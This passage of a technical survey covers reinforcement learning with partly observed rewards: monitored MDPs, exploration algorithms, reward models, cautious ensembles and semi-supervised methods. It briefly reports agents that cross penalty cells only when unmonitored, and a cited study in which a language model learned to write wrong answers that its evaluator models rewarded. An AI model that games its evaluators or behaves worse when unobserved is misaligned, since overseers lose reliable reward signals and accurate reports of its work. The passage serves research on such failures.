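Events in the environment can change the monitor's state. For example, the robot may turn the camera on by driving into a button on the wall. But the monitor never affects the environment's rewards, so a robot that earns −1 for watering a wet fern on camera can conclude that it would also earn −1 off camera. If its designers merged the environment and the monitor into one process, the robot would have to learn the two rewards separately, and it could never learn the off-camera reward because it never sees a reward off camera.

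### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless tasks

Every monitored MDP has an optimal policy, since the true rewards exist whether or not the agent sees them. Whether the agent can find that policy depends on which reward functions it cannot distinguish from the true one. Parisi and colleagues call a task *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal for all of these reward functions, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An unsolvable task is *hopeless* if the agent's observations rule out no reward function, as when the monitor always returns ⊥. In a hopeless task, the agent can maximise only the monitor's rewards.

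In most unsolvable tasks, the agent can still learn that some policies are better than others. Suppose a grid contains a goal worth +1 and one square whose reward is always hidden, while every other square is visibly worth 0. The agent can't tell whether to cross the square with the hidden reward, but it can tell that walking around it to the goal is better than standing still.

A hidden reward can also be harmless, for example when the agent collects it no matter how it acts. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a task is unsolvable if any of the environment's rewards can never be seen. By that definition, a task is unsolvable even if its only hidden reward is harmless and the agent can learn to behave optimally.

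### When a table of reward estimates is enough

The simplest successful algorithm keeps a table R̂ with the average observed reward for each environment state and action. The monitor's state doesn't appear in this table, so an average learned on camera also applies off camera. The agent updates the table only when it receives a number, but it uses the table at every step, including those where it receives ⊥:

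Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s and a are the joint state and action, sᵉ and aᵉ are their environment parts, and α is a learning rate that shrinks over time. Parisi and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to an optimal policy in any task with finitely many states and actions that meets three conditions:

- The agent can get from any joint state to any other.
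- For every environment state and action, the agent will see the reward if it explores for long enough.
- The monitor is *truthful*, meaning that it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

The agent must also keep trying every action in every state while gradually shifting towards the best ones. It then sees every environment reward infinitely often, so the averages in the table approach the true means, and the update above approaches ordinary Q-learning with visible rewards. These conditions are sufficient, but some may be unnecessary.

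Parisi and colleagues compared this algorithm with four others on a nine-cell grid, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and each monitored step gave −0.2. In the simplest version, the agent could ask to see its reward at any step. A harder version added penalty cells worth −10. The hardest also removed the option of asking, so the agent had to turn the monitor on or off by moving into a button. The table shows which algorithms learned the optimal policy. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 runs.

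| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple grid | With penalties | With penalties and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | No | No | No |
| Skip the update | No | No | No |
| Separate values for environment and monitor, added together | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate values, environment first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use the reward table | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that counted unobserved rewards (⊥) as 0 walked over the penalty cells unmonitored and asked to see the reward only at the goal. An agent that skipped updates when the reward was unobserved learned nothing about unmonitored steps, so it asked for monitoring at every step, which reduced its total reward. In the button version, this agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

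The two algorithms with separate values failed only in the button version. In the top-left corner with the monitor on, the environment's values were highest for the safe route down, while the monitor's values were highest for a quick exit to the right, across the penalty cells, to stop the negative rewards for monitoring. When the agent added the two, walking into the wall had the highest total. The version that put the environment first never made the short detour to switch the monitor off, because the detour had no value in the environment.

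When the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast as one that relied on the reward table.

### Why optimism fails

The convergence proof requires the agent to try everything but doesn't specify an efficient way to do it. The usual approach in ordinary reinforcement learning is optimism, where the agent assumes that an unfamiliar action is very good and tries it. Either the action is good, or the agent sees a disappointing reward and lowers its estimate.

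*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how optimistic exploration fails when the agent cannot see a disappointing reward. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the other. If it sees its rewards, it takes the small coin, lowers its estimate of that coin's value and eventually tries the right end. In a second version, the agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. It takes the small coin without pressing the button, receives ⊥ and has no reason to lower its estimate. Both coins still look equally valuable and the left one is closer, so the agent goes left every time.

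The agent never presses the button, for the same reason that optimistic agents and Thompson sampling never accept a penalty to query the reward. Filling in the missing rewards from a table doesn't help either, since the table can't improve until the agent presses the button.

More frequent rewards would not solve the problem. In another version of the corridor, every empty cell has a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin. An optimistic agent still takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner, even though the penalties should guide it to the right.

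In the corridor, the agent fails to look at a reward that it could see. If no button exists, an optimistic agent may instead keep returning forever to a state whose reward it can never observe. Many optimistic algorithms add a bonus of β/√N to an estimated reward, where N is the number of times the agent has observed that reward and β is a constant. The bonus shrinks to a tenth of β after 100 observations, but if the agent can never observe the reward, the bonus never shrinks, however often the agent visits.

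Some alternatives to optimism would lead an agent to press a button that makes the reward visible. The agent can choose actions for the information it expects them to provide, but calculating this is usually intractable even in small problems. It can also give itself bonuses for novelty, but it may stop exploring before it has seen the important rewards if the bonuses fade too quickly, or explore for too long if they are too large.

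### Exploring without using the reward

The remedy in *Beyond Optimism* is to keep reward estimates out of exploration altogether. Kazemipour and colleagues call the algorithm Directed-E², short for Directed Exploration-Exploitation. At each step t, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the combination of joint state and action that it has tried least often, and makes this its goal. It breaks ties in a fixed order, so it keeps the same goal until it gets there.
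2. It calculates log(t)/N, where N is the number of times it has tried the goal.
3. If the result is above a fixed threshold, it takes a step towards the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The combinations include the monitor's state, so one of them is "take the large coin with the monitor on." The agent will therefore eventually press the button, even if it estimates that doing so is not worthwhile.

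The agent learns how to reach each goal with a separate value function, which uses a reward of 1 for trying the goal and 0 for everything else. The agent generates this reward itself, so the monitor can't hide it. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, so the action with the highest value usually lies on the fastest route. The agent also sometimes moves at random because its early estimates of these routes are poor.

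Exploration becomes rarer because log(t) grows so slowly. With a threshold of 1, the agent must have tried every combination 10 times by step 10,000 but only 14 times by step 1,000,000. Parisi and colleagues prove that if there are n combinations and the agent needs at most D steps on average to reach any of them, the expected share of its time spent exploring is below

nD(log(t)/threshold + 1)/t

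With 100 combinations, D = 20 and a threshold of 1, this is about 3% after a million steps. The agent therefore ends up following its estimated values nearly all the time, after trying everything often enough to make the reward table accurate. The proof assumes the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Parisi and colleagues compared Directed-E² with five other exploration methods, all of which also used a reward table. The simplest monitor hid half of all non-zero rewards at random. Other monitors required the agent to accept a penalty to see each reward, press a button, find out which of several experts was available, or carry out a correct sequence of penalized actions. Directed-E² was the only method that learned the optimal policy in the great majority of its 100 runs for every combination of environment and monitor. Pure optimism was the best method when all rewards were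 visible and nothing happened by chance, but it settled on worse policies when half of the non-zero rewards were hidden at random.

The algorithm's main weakness is that it treats all combinations as equally worth trying. It also needs a lot of memory because each goal has its own table of values. The tables have 10,000 entries in total with 100 combinations, and 100 million with 10,000 combinations.

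### The snake and the treasure

Directed-E² needs every reward to be visible under some condition. If a reward is always hidden, its entry in the reward table keeps its random initial value. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can go in three directions. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which.

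They adopt a cautious objective that Parisi and colleagues proposed for unsolvable tasks. Among all the reward functions that are indistinguishable from the true one, the worst gives every reward that can never be seen the lowest possible value. The *minimax-optimal policy* is the best policy for this worst case. Here the worst case has a snake on the left, so the policy goes up to the gold, even if the treasure is really on the left. When every reward can be seen, only one reward function fits the observations, so the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

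An agent can't adopt this policy from the start, because it has seen no rewards yet and would avoid everything. It needs to find out which rewards it can see, but it must also eventually stop trying to see the others.

### Monitored MBIE-EB

Kazemipour and colleagues propose Monitored MBIE-EB, which extends a standard optimistic method called model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. "Model-based" means the agent estimates the transitions and rewards, then plans as if its estimates were correct. The bonus makes it favour actions it knows little about.

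In a monitored MDP, the agent has several things to learn, and Monitored MBIE-EB gives each its own bonus. The reward it uses for planning is

R̄ᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵉ/√N(sᵉ, aᵉ) + βᵐ/√N(sᵐ, aᵐ) + β/√N(s, a)

R̄ᵉ and R̄ᵐ are the average rewards observed so far from the environment and the monitor. The three bonuses account for uncertainty about the environment's reward, the monitor's reward and the transitions. N(sᵉ, aᵉ) counts only the times the agent observed the environment's reward.

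Keeping separate counts for the environment and the monitor greatly reduces the exploration needed. If the environment has 500 state-action pairs and the monitor has 20, there are 10,000 joint combinations but only 520 average rewards to learn. Directed-E² also shares its reward estimates across monitor states, but it is still designed to try all 10,000 combinations equally often.

With this formula alone, the agent would keep returning to permanently hidden rewards, because N(sᵉ, aᵉ) would never grow. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward it has never seen, with no bonus for the environment's reward. After one observation, it switches to the average plus the bonus.

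The worst-case value can make the agent give up too early. A reward that is visible on one visit in 20 will probably be missing on the first few visits, and the agent might then stay away for good. To prevent this, the algorithm sets aside some episodes for trying to observe rewards. In these episodes, the agent ignores how much it would earn and plans to reach rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts with a given joint state and action, the main part of the bonus for trying again is

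1 − e^(−c/n)

where c is a constant. This is the highest chance of seeing the reward that is still plausible after n failures. With c = 3, for example, it is the chance at which n failures in a row would have a probability of e⁻³, or 5%. It falls from 0.95 after one failure to 0.26 after 10 and 0.03 after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear. A smaller bonus encourages it to try joint combinations that it has rarely tried.

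The theoretical version of the algorithm puts these observation episodes at the start. In practice, Kazemipour and colleagues spread them out so that the number of observation episodes grows with the logarithm of the total. With a base of 2, that would be about 10 of the first 1,000 episodes and 20 of the first million. The agent uses its other episodes to pursue the minimax-optimal policy.

### How long learning takes

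Earlier proofs for monitored MDPs showed only that an algorithm would succeed eventually. Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on how long it takes. With high probability, Monitored MBIE-EB follows a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible at all but

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps, up to constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. The true rewards can't be lower than the worst case, so the bound also limits how badly the agent can really do.

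The factor 1/ρ is the average number of attempts needed to see a reward once. To observe a reward 100 times, the agent must make about 100 attempts if the reward is always visible and 2,000 if it is visible 5% of the time. The agent also needs more attempts to conclude that a reward is never visible. If the reward is visible 5% of the time, there is still about a 5% chance that 60 attempts in a row won't show it, so the agent can't safely give up much sooner. At 0.1% visibility, it needs about 3,000 attempts. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a lower bound for bandits with partly visible rewards, which shows that no algorithm can substantially improve on the 1/ρ factor.

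Rewards that are never visible don't affect ρ. A task with many permanently hidden rewards can therefore have a better bound than one where every reward can be seen but one is seen only once in a million attempts.

The other factors make the bound far too large to use for planning an experiment. Halving ε multiplies it by eight, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't provide practical settings, and they tuned the bonuses by hand for each environment.

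### Results in small environments

The first test, River Swim, is a standard exploration problem. The agent can always move left, but when it tries to move right, the current may hold it in place or push it back. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. All rewards were visible in this test, and Monitored MBIE-EB still did much better than Directed-E² because it plans with a model.

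The second test, Bottleneck, is a grid with gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1 and a snake worth −10. Some other cells are also worth −10, but the agent can never see their rewards. It can see the other rewards only while a monitor is on, and it loses 0.2 reward for each step the monitor is on. In one version, the monitor always shows these rewards, and in another it shows them 5% of the time. Monitored MBIE-EB learned the minimax-optimal policy in both versions, though much more slowly in the second. Directed-E² did not learn it in either version and kept walking into the cells whose rewards are never visible.

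This comparison favors the worst-case assumption because the hidden cells were worth −10, the lowest possible reward, so the agent was right to avoid them. Directed-E² was also at a disadvantage because its reward estimates started at random values. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually learn the minimax-optimal policy if those estimates started at the lowest possible reward.

They then ran both algorithms on 48 benchmarks from the earlier work on Directed-E². Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. These tasks are solvable, so the results are evidence that Monitored MBIE-EB explores more efficiently, but they provide little evidence about its caution.

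Monitored MBIE-EB can also use a description of the monitor supplied in advance. In the 5% version of Bottleneck, an agent that knew how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the minimax-optimal policy. It did not have to learn what the button did or how often rewards would appear, but it still had to wait for the rewards themselves. In a home, designers could often supply this kind of knowledge, such as the owner's working hours or the area a camera covers.

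### What the worst case costs

We can measure the price of caution by giving the snake and treasure example the rewards from Bottleneck. If the treasure is on the left with probability p, going left has a mean reward of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

The expected reward for going left is higher than the 0.1 for the gold when p, the probability of treasure, is above about 0.92. An agent that is 95% sure of the treasure and acts on its average reward function would go left, for an expected reward of 0.45. The minimax-optimal policy takes the gold whatever p is. Many designers would accept the lower expected reward to avoid a snake worth −10.

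Caution is harder to defend when the worst case is mild. Suppose the alternative to the treasure is an empty room worth 0. The minimax-optimal policy still takes the gold, giving up a possible gain of 0.9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. An agent minimising its largest possible regret would go left.

The watering robot could have this problem with a pot that nobody ever looks at. If watering it might earn −1 and leaving it alone is known to earn 0, the robot will never water it, and the plant will die. The policy also depends on the lowest reward that the designers consider possible. If they enter −10 to be safe when nothing in the house is worse than −1, the robot will make long detours around harmless places.

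### If the monitor is wrong or selective

The guarantees for all these algorithms assume a truthful monitor. This is stricter than necessary for the reward table, because zero-mean noise drawn on each visit would average out, though an error fixed for each state would remain. Such an error would be especially harmful to Monitored MBIE-EB, since one false +1 from a broken sensor is enough to end the agent's caution about that state. The agent would then add a bonus to the false reward and return to the state.

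A monitor can also mislead the agent when every reward it shows is correct. The definition of truthfulness allows the chance of seeing a reward to depend on the reward itself. The random monitor in *Beyond Optimism*, for example, always shows rewards of zero but hides half of the others. This does no harm if a given state and action always earn the same reward. But suppose that watering a certain plant earns 1 half the time and 0 half the time. In 100 visits, the robot would see about 50 zeros and 25 ones, for an average of 0.33 instead of 0.5, and more visits would not correct the error. An owner who speaks up only when something goes wrong would make an action that usually succeeds look as if it always fails. The convergence proof therefore also requires that the chance of seeing a reward not depend on its size on that visit.

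Directed-E² and Monitored MBIE-EB store a separate estimate for every state in a table. This limits them to small environments, and it means they cannot use observed rewards to estimate unobserved ones in similar states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling address both limits by replacing the table with function approximation.

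## Reward models that extend to states without observed rewards

Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace the table of average rewards with a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward from the robot's view of the room and its action. Like the table, the reward model learns only from observed rewards but gives a reward at every step. A second network, the Q-network, replaces the table of action values and trains on the predicted rewards. As before, only the action values depend on the monitor's state.

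Mohammedalamen and Bowling compare this method with two others that have no reward model. *Zero-filling* counts every ⊥ as 0, and *discarding* trains the Q-network only on steps with an observed reward.

### Paying to be monitored

In the first experiment, the robot can ask to be monitored at any step. Each request carries a penalty of 0.2 and reveals the reward for that step, so the robot should ask while it is learning and then stop. It did this with a reward model and came close to the best possible return, but with zero-filling or discarding it never stopped asking. The area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster or ends with a higher return, was 20.0 with a reward model, 14.3 with zero-filling and −0.9 with discarding, using the best settings found for each.

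Why the two simpler methods failed as they did is less clear. The zero-filling robot asked at every step, and the discarding robot asked only when it watered. The nine-cell grid of Parisi and colleagues produced the reverse pattern, which is easier to explain. If ⊥ counts as 0, asking during a good pour raises the recorded reward from 0 to 0.8, but asking while crossing the floor lowers it to −0.2. A zero-filling robot should therefore ask only when it pours. Mohammedalamen and Bowling don't discuss the difference.

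Training beyond about 6 million steps also undid some of the reward model's success. The robot's return fell, and it began asking to be monitored again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks had lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, but leave this for future work.

### A room with one side monitored

In the second experiment, the robot can't ask to be monitored. It sees its rewards in the left half of the room but never in the right, and each half has the same number of plants. With a reward model, the robot earned nearly the same true reward in both halves.

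The zero-filling robot watered plants only on the left and often spilled water on the floor, presumably because a spill on the right counted as 0 instead of −0.2. The discarding robot watered some plants on the right but avoided those near the walls.

Although the robot succeeds at this task, the task is still unsolvable by the definition of Parisi and colleagues. The robot would observe exactly the same things in a second room where watering a dry plant on the right earned −1. It would therefore water the same plants there and be penalized for each dry one on the right.

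The robot could have told the two sides of the room apart. Its window reaches five cells in each direction, so in a room ten cells wide the robot always sees the left wall but not the right one from the left half, and the reverse from the right half. The observed rewards fit the rule "+1 for watering a dry plant" and the rule "+1 if the left wall is in view and −1 if the right wall is" equally well.

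The data could not determine the unobserved rewards. The network filled them in because it tends to make similar predictions for similar views, and those predictions happened to be correct in this room. If the designers know beforehand that location doesn't affect the reward, they can rule out the second room and the task becomes solvable, but the formal definition does not include that assumption.

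### Cacti on the unmonitored side

The third experiment uses the same method in a room where similarity is misleading. Each half of the room has four ordinary plants, and the right half also has four cacti. Watering a cactus earns −1, but the robot never sees this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although its input coded them differently.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. The input describes each cell's contents with three numbers: [1, 1, 0] for an ordinary plant, [0, 1, 1] for a cactus and [0, 0, 0] for bare floor. Suppose the predicted reward for watering something dry is a sum of these numbers with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The ordinary plants on the left require w₁ + w₂ = 1 and provide no evidence about w₃. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent, the standard training method, raises w₁ and w₂ to 0.5 each and leaves w₃ at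 zero. The prediction for a cactus is then w₂ + w₃ = 0.5, so the robot waters it. The linear-Gaussian model would have given this prediction a wide margin, but a single network gives only the prediction.

Reward models for real robots can fail in a similar way. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train models to score a robot's progress from 1 to 5, given a video of the robot and its instruction. Their largest source of videos contains only successes. To create examples of failure, they pair some videos with instructions the robot did not carry out and cut others short.

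Without these added failures, the smaller of their two models did just as well on test videos from RoboArena, a source that already included real failures. Its average error there was 0.797 points, compared with 0.806 for the model trained on everything. On the full benchmark, which covers 14 types of robot, leaving out the added failures raised the error from 0.845 to 1.450, a problem that testing only on RoboArena would not have revealed.

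A reward model trained on broader data can be useful on new tasks. Lee and colleagues used their larger model to train a robot arm on two tasks that were not in the model's training data. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. With human rewards, the success rates reached 75% and 90%. The larger model was still unreliable in places. Its average error for one two-armed robot was 1.394 points, about twice its overall error.

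Reward models for language models have the same weakness. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), they often fail on answers written by a different model, on harder questions and in new subject areas, because their training data are not diverse enough.

### Measuring overgeneralisation

Mohammedalamen and Bowling define overgeneralisation as the ratio of two average squared errors:

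(error of the reward model where the reward is ⊥) / (error where the reward is observed)

They interpret a ratio near 1 as good generalisation and a much larger one as overgeneralisation. The ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013 in the half-monitored room and 2.05 × 10⁹ in the room with cacti.

The second figure says little about how badly the robot behaved. Suppose 5% of the unobserved steps are pours on a cactus, for which the model predicts +1 instead of −1, and all its other predictions there are correct. Each bad prediction has a squared error of 4, so the average is 0.2. The ratio then depends entirely on how closely the model fits the rewards it has seen:

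| Error on observed steps | Error on unobserved steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 0.0000000001 | 0.2 | 2,000,000,000 |

The model is equally wrong about the cacti in every row. The first row would count as good generalisation by this ratio, because the model is just as wrong about the rewards it has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling point out that the ratio keeps growing as the model improves on monitored states. It is also unstable when the denominator is so close to zero. They report a margin of ±6.83 × 10¹³ for the cactus room, over 30,000 times the ratio itself.

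By contrast, the robot reward model without added failures had an average error of 1.45 points on a five-point scale on the full benchmark, which is serious even though it is only 1.8 times the error on RoboArena. Reporting the two errors separately, along with the true reward that the agent loses, is more informative than giving only their ratio. Only the experimenters can do this, because all of these measures require the rewards that the agent never sees.

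### Preparing for the worst few reward models

Many reward models can fit the same observed rewards but make different predictions elsewhere. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to make an agent careful in unfamiliar situations. In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for choosing the right label out of ten and 0 for a wrong one. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing. An agent with a single reward model asked for help less than 2% of the time, because one over-optimistic prediction among the ten labels is enough to make it choose that label instead.

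Their method, k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation, works as follows:

1. Train many reward models on the same observed rewards, starting each from different random weights.
2. Start with a random policy and draw N of the models.
3. Find the k models under which the current policy does worst, and average their rewards.
4. Under this average, calculate how much more each action would earn than the current policy. Add any gain to a running total for that action.
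5. Change the policy so that it chooses each action in proportion to its total. Then draw N models again and repeat.

For example, suppose the agent is looking at a boot, and its policy is equally likely to answer "5" or ask for help. If the k worst models predict 0 for "5", the policy earns 0.125 on average. Asking for help would earn 0.125 more than this average and answering "5" would earn less, so after this first round the policy always asks for help.

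The ratio k/N sets the level of caution. When k = N, the agent acts on the average reward function. When k is smaller and N is large, it maximises its average return over roughly the worst fraction k/N of the reward functions, known as the conditional value at risk. The minimax-optimal policy of Kazemipour and colleagues is more cautious because it gives every permanently hidden reward the lowest possible value, which would keep the watering robot out of the unmonitored half. The k-of-N method uses only reward functions that the trained models produce, so the robot can still water a fern there if the models all predict a reward for doing so.

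The level of caution also depends on whether the agent selects the worst models for each situation or for all situations together. In the 2021 version of *Learning to Be Cautious*, a 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of clothing images when it selected the worst models for each image separately, but on only 29% when it selected them for the whole collection. A model that is worst for the collection may still predict a high reward for a particular image, such as one of a boot.

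### Unfamiliar plants

Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapt this method for their fourth experiment. They train 500 reward models, which takes about 83 hours of GPU time. For each state, they draw ten models, average the k lowest predicted rewards, and repeat this 50 times. They then train the Q-network using the mean of these 50 averages as the reward.

Suppose ten models predict rewards of −0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7 for watering an unfamiliar plant. The 10-of-10 policy uses their mean of 0.6 and waters it. The 5-of-10 policy uses the mean of the lowest five, −0.06, and the 1-of-10 policy uses the lowest, −0.9, so neither waters it. If all ten models predict about 1 for watering a fern, all three policies water it.

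In this experiment, the monitored half contains ordinary plants and cacti, so the robot can learn about both. The unmonitored half also has four plants of new types, each with its own code. As a rough guide to what to expect, fitting the ordinary plants in the linear example requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and fitting the cacti requires w₂ + w₃ = −1. The weights 1 − c, c and −1 − c satisfy both conditions for any c, and training from zero weights leads to c = 0. The table shows the resulting predictions and how many times per episode each policy watered each type, averaged over 30 runs.

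| Plant | Linear prediction | With c = 0 | Single model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 1 | 1 | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 1 | 1 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, [1, 0, 0] | 1 − c | 1 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New, [1, 1, 1] | −c | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New, [0, 1, 0] | c | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
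| New, [1, 0, 1] | −2c | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| New, [0, 0, 1] | −1 − c | −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

[1, 0, 0] was the only new type that the agent with the single reward model watered often, and the only one with a positive prediction when c = 0. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call it a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's.

Compared with the single model, the 5-of-10 policy watered this type 80% less and the 1-of-10 policy 81% less. Most of the reduction came from using an ensemble, since the 10-of-10 policy, which has no aversion to risk, cut the average from 4.01 to 1.23. The single model's average is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

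Whether watering less is an improvement depends on what the new plants need, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling report no true reward for watering them. The 1-of-10 policy would earn 3.26 less per episode than the single model if each pour on [1, 0, 0] earned +1, and 3.26 more if each pour earned −1.

Caution also reduced the watering of ordinary plants. Compared with the 10-of-10 policy, the 1-of-10 policy made about 0.5 fewer pours per episode on new plants but 1.2 fewer on ordinary ones. Assuming all those ordinary pours would have earned +1, the extra caution increases total reward only if the penalty for watering a new plant is more than about 2.3 per pour, over twice the penalty for watering a cactus.

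### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong answer

A k-of-N policy is cautious only where its reward models disagree. When the 1-of-20 policy was given letters instead of clothing, it asked for help on 68% of the letters but still treated some, such as "o", "s" and "z", as digits.

Networks can also agree because their designers built them alike. In the linear example, c depends entirely on the starting weights, because no observed reward affects it. If all 500 models started close to zero, they would all predict about 1 for watering [1, 0, 0], and even a 1-of-10 policy would water it.

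Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study simplified neural networks that have more parameters than data points and train only their last layer. They prove that the variance among such networks measures how far their predictions are from those of an infinitely wide network. It doesn't generally measure how much relevant data is missing. If the same holds for reward models, larger networks could agree more, and a k-of-N policy could become less cautious, without any new evidence about the reward. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the members of an ensemble of graph neural networks were so alike that the measured epistemic uncertainty fell to nearly zero.

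Agreement can even be greatest when the ensemble's average is least reliable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges, which may be reward models or language models, whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ. Apart from fixed differences in how generously they score, the expected variance among their scores for one answer is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

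For ten judges with σ = 1 and independent errors, their disagreement is 0.9, and the error of their average has a variance of 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.09, but the variance of the average's error rises to 0.91.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that neither the judges' scores nor their disagreement can reveal an error they all share, as with moisture sensors from one badly calibrated batch.

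Shared errors are common in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Kohli estimated that the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

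Ensembles still help when some of the errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a language model trains on the average of n unbiased reward models with independent errors, its expected true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n. The paper warns that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may not meet this condition.

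Afrin and Shihab found modest gains when they used judges to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging the scores of five judges led to a correct pick 2.8 percentage points more often than relying on single judges. Using the lowest of the five scores, a cautious rule similar to 1-of-5, was not clearly better than using the average.

Training against an ensemble is a harder test, because the learner can search for answers that all the evaluators overrate. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on similar problems, using as its reward the average confidence of four evaluator models that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. In another run, 1% of the evaluation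 prompts included the true answer, and accuracy declined only slightly.

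## Learning from a few labelled episodes and many unlabelled ones

The reward models and ensembles described so far learn only from states with observed rewards. An agent usually has far more unlabelled experience, and some methods also learn from it. Paul Christiano described this problem in a 2016 essay, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward in only some episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The labels may arrive at random, or the agent may ask for them, as in the queries described above. An agent that ignored the unlabelled episodes would learn slowly. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label.

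### What unlabelled episodes can teach

Suppose the watering robot's owner watches 20 of its 1,000 episodes, picked at random. All 1,000 show how quickly soil dries and which way the robot moves when it turns its wheels. That is 50 times as much data about transitions as in the 20 labelled episodes alone, so the typical error in the estimated transition probabilities is about a seventh as large.

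Unlabelled episodes also help a neural network learn a useful representation, such as one that separates plants from furniture. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly learns a representation from the many steps that earn zero reward. Its method outperformed purely supervised reward inference on Atari games and robotic manipulation.

Finally, unlabelled episodes show which states occur. If 5% of episodes include a cactus, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 labelled ones does. The other 980 will include about 49 cactus episodes, from which the robot can learn that cacti are common enough to matter, but not whether they need water. It will eventually find out if episodes are labelled at random, but it never would in the half-monitored room.

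An algorithm that learns action values from an unlabelled step has to use a number in place of the missing reward. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose that number.

### Inferring the reward from earlier successes

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, developed the first practical algorithm of this kind for large neural networks. In their version, the reward function is the same in every setting, but the agent observes the reward only in some of them. A robot might see its reward in a laboratory, where it can practise indefinitely, but not in the wider range of places where it has to work.

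Their algorithm, S3G, has four steps:

1. Train a policy in the labelled settings on the true reward, with a bonus for varied behaviour, and record its episodes.
2. Run a second policy in the unlabelled settings and record its episodes too.
3. Fit a reward model that makes the episodes from step 1 as probable as possible.
4. Train the second policy on this reward model, then go back to step 2.

This is inverse reinforcement learning, with the agent's own past successes in place of an expert's demonstrations. Step 3 assumes that the probability of an episode is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. If only three episodes were possible, with totals of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The reward model therefore maximises

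(average predicted R of the recorded successes) − log Z

where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible episodes, which the algorithm estimates from samples. The first term raises the predicted reward of the successes. The second lowers that of everything else, including whatever the second policy is currently doing, unless it resembles a success.

Finn and colleagues tested S3G in simulations where the unlabelled settings were mostly harder than the labelled ones. The table gives success rates over a range of settings. "Reward regression" fits a reward model directly to the observed rewards, then uses it in the unlabelled settings.

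| Task | Labelled settings only | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around a taller obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Move a heavier arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jump over a higher wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, where an arm had to find its target in a camera image, S3G raised the success rate from 69% to 92%.

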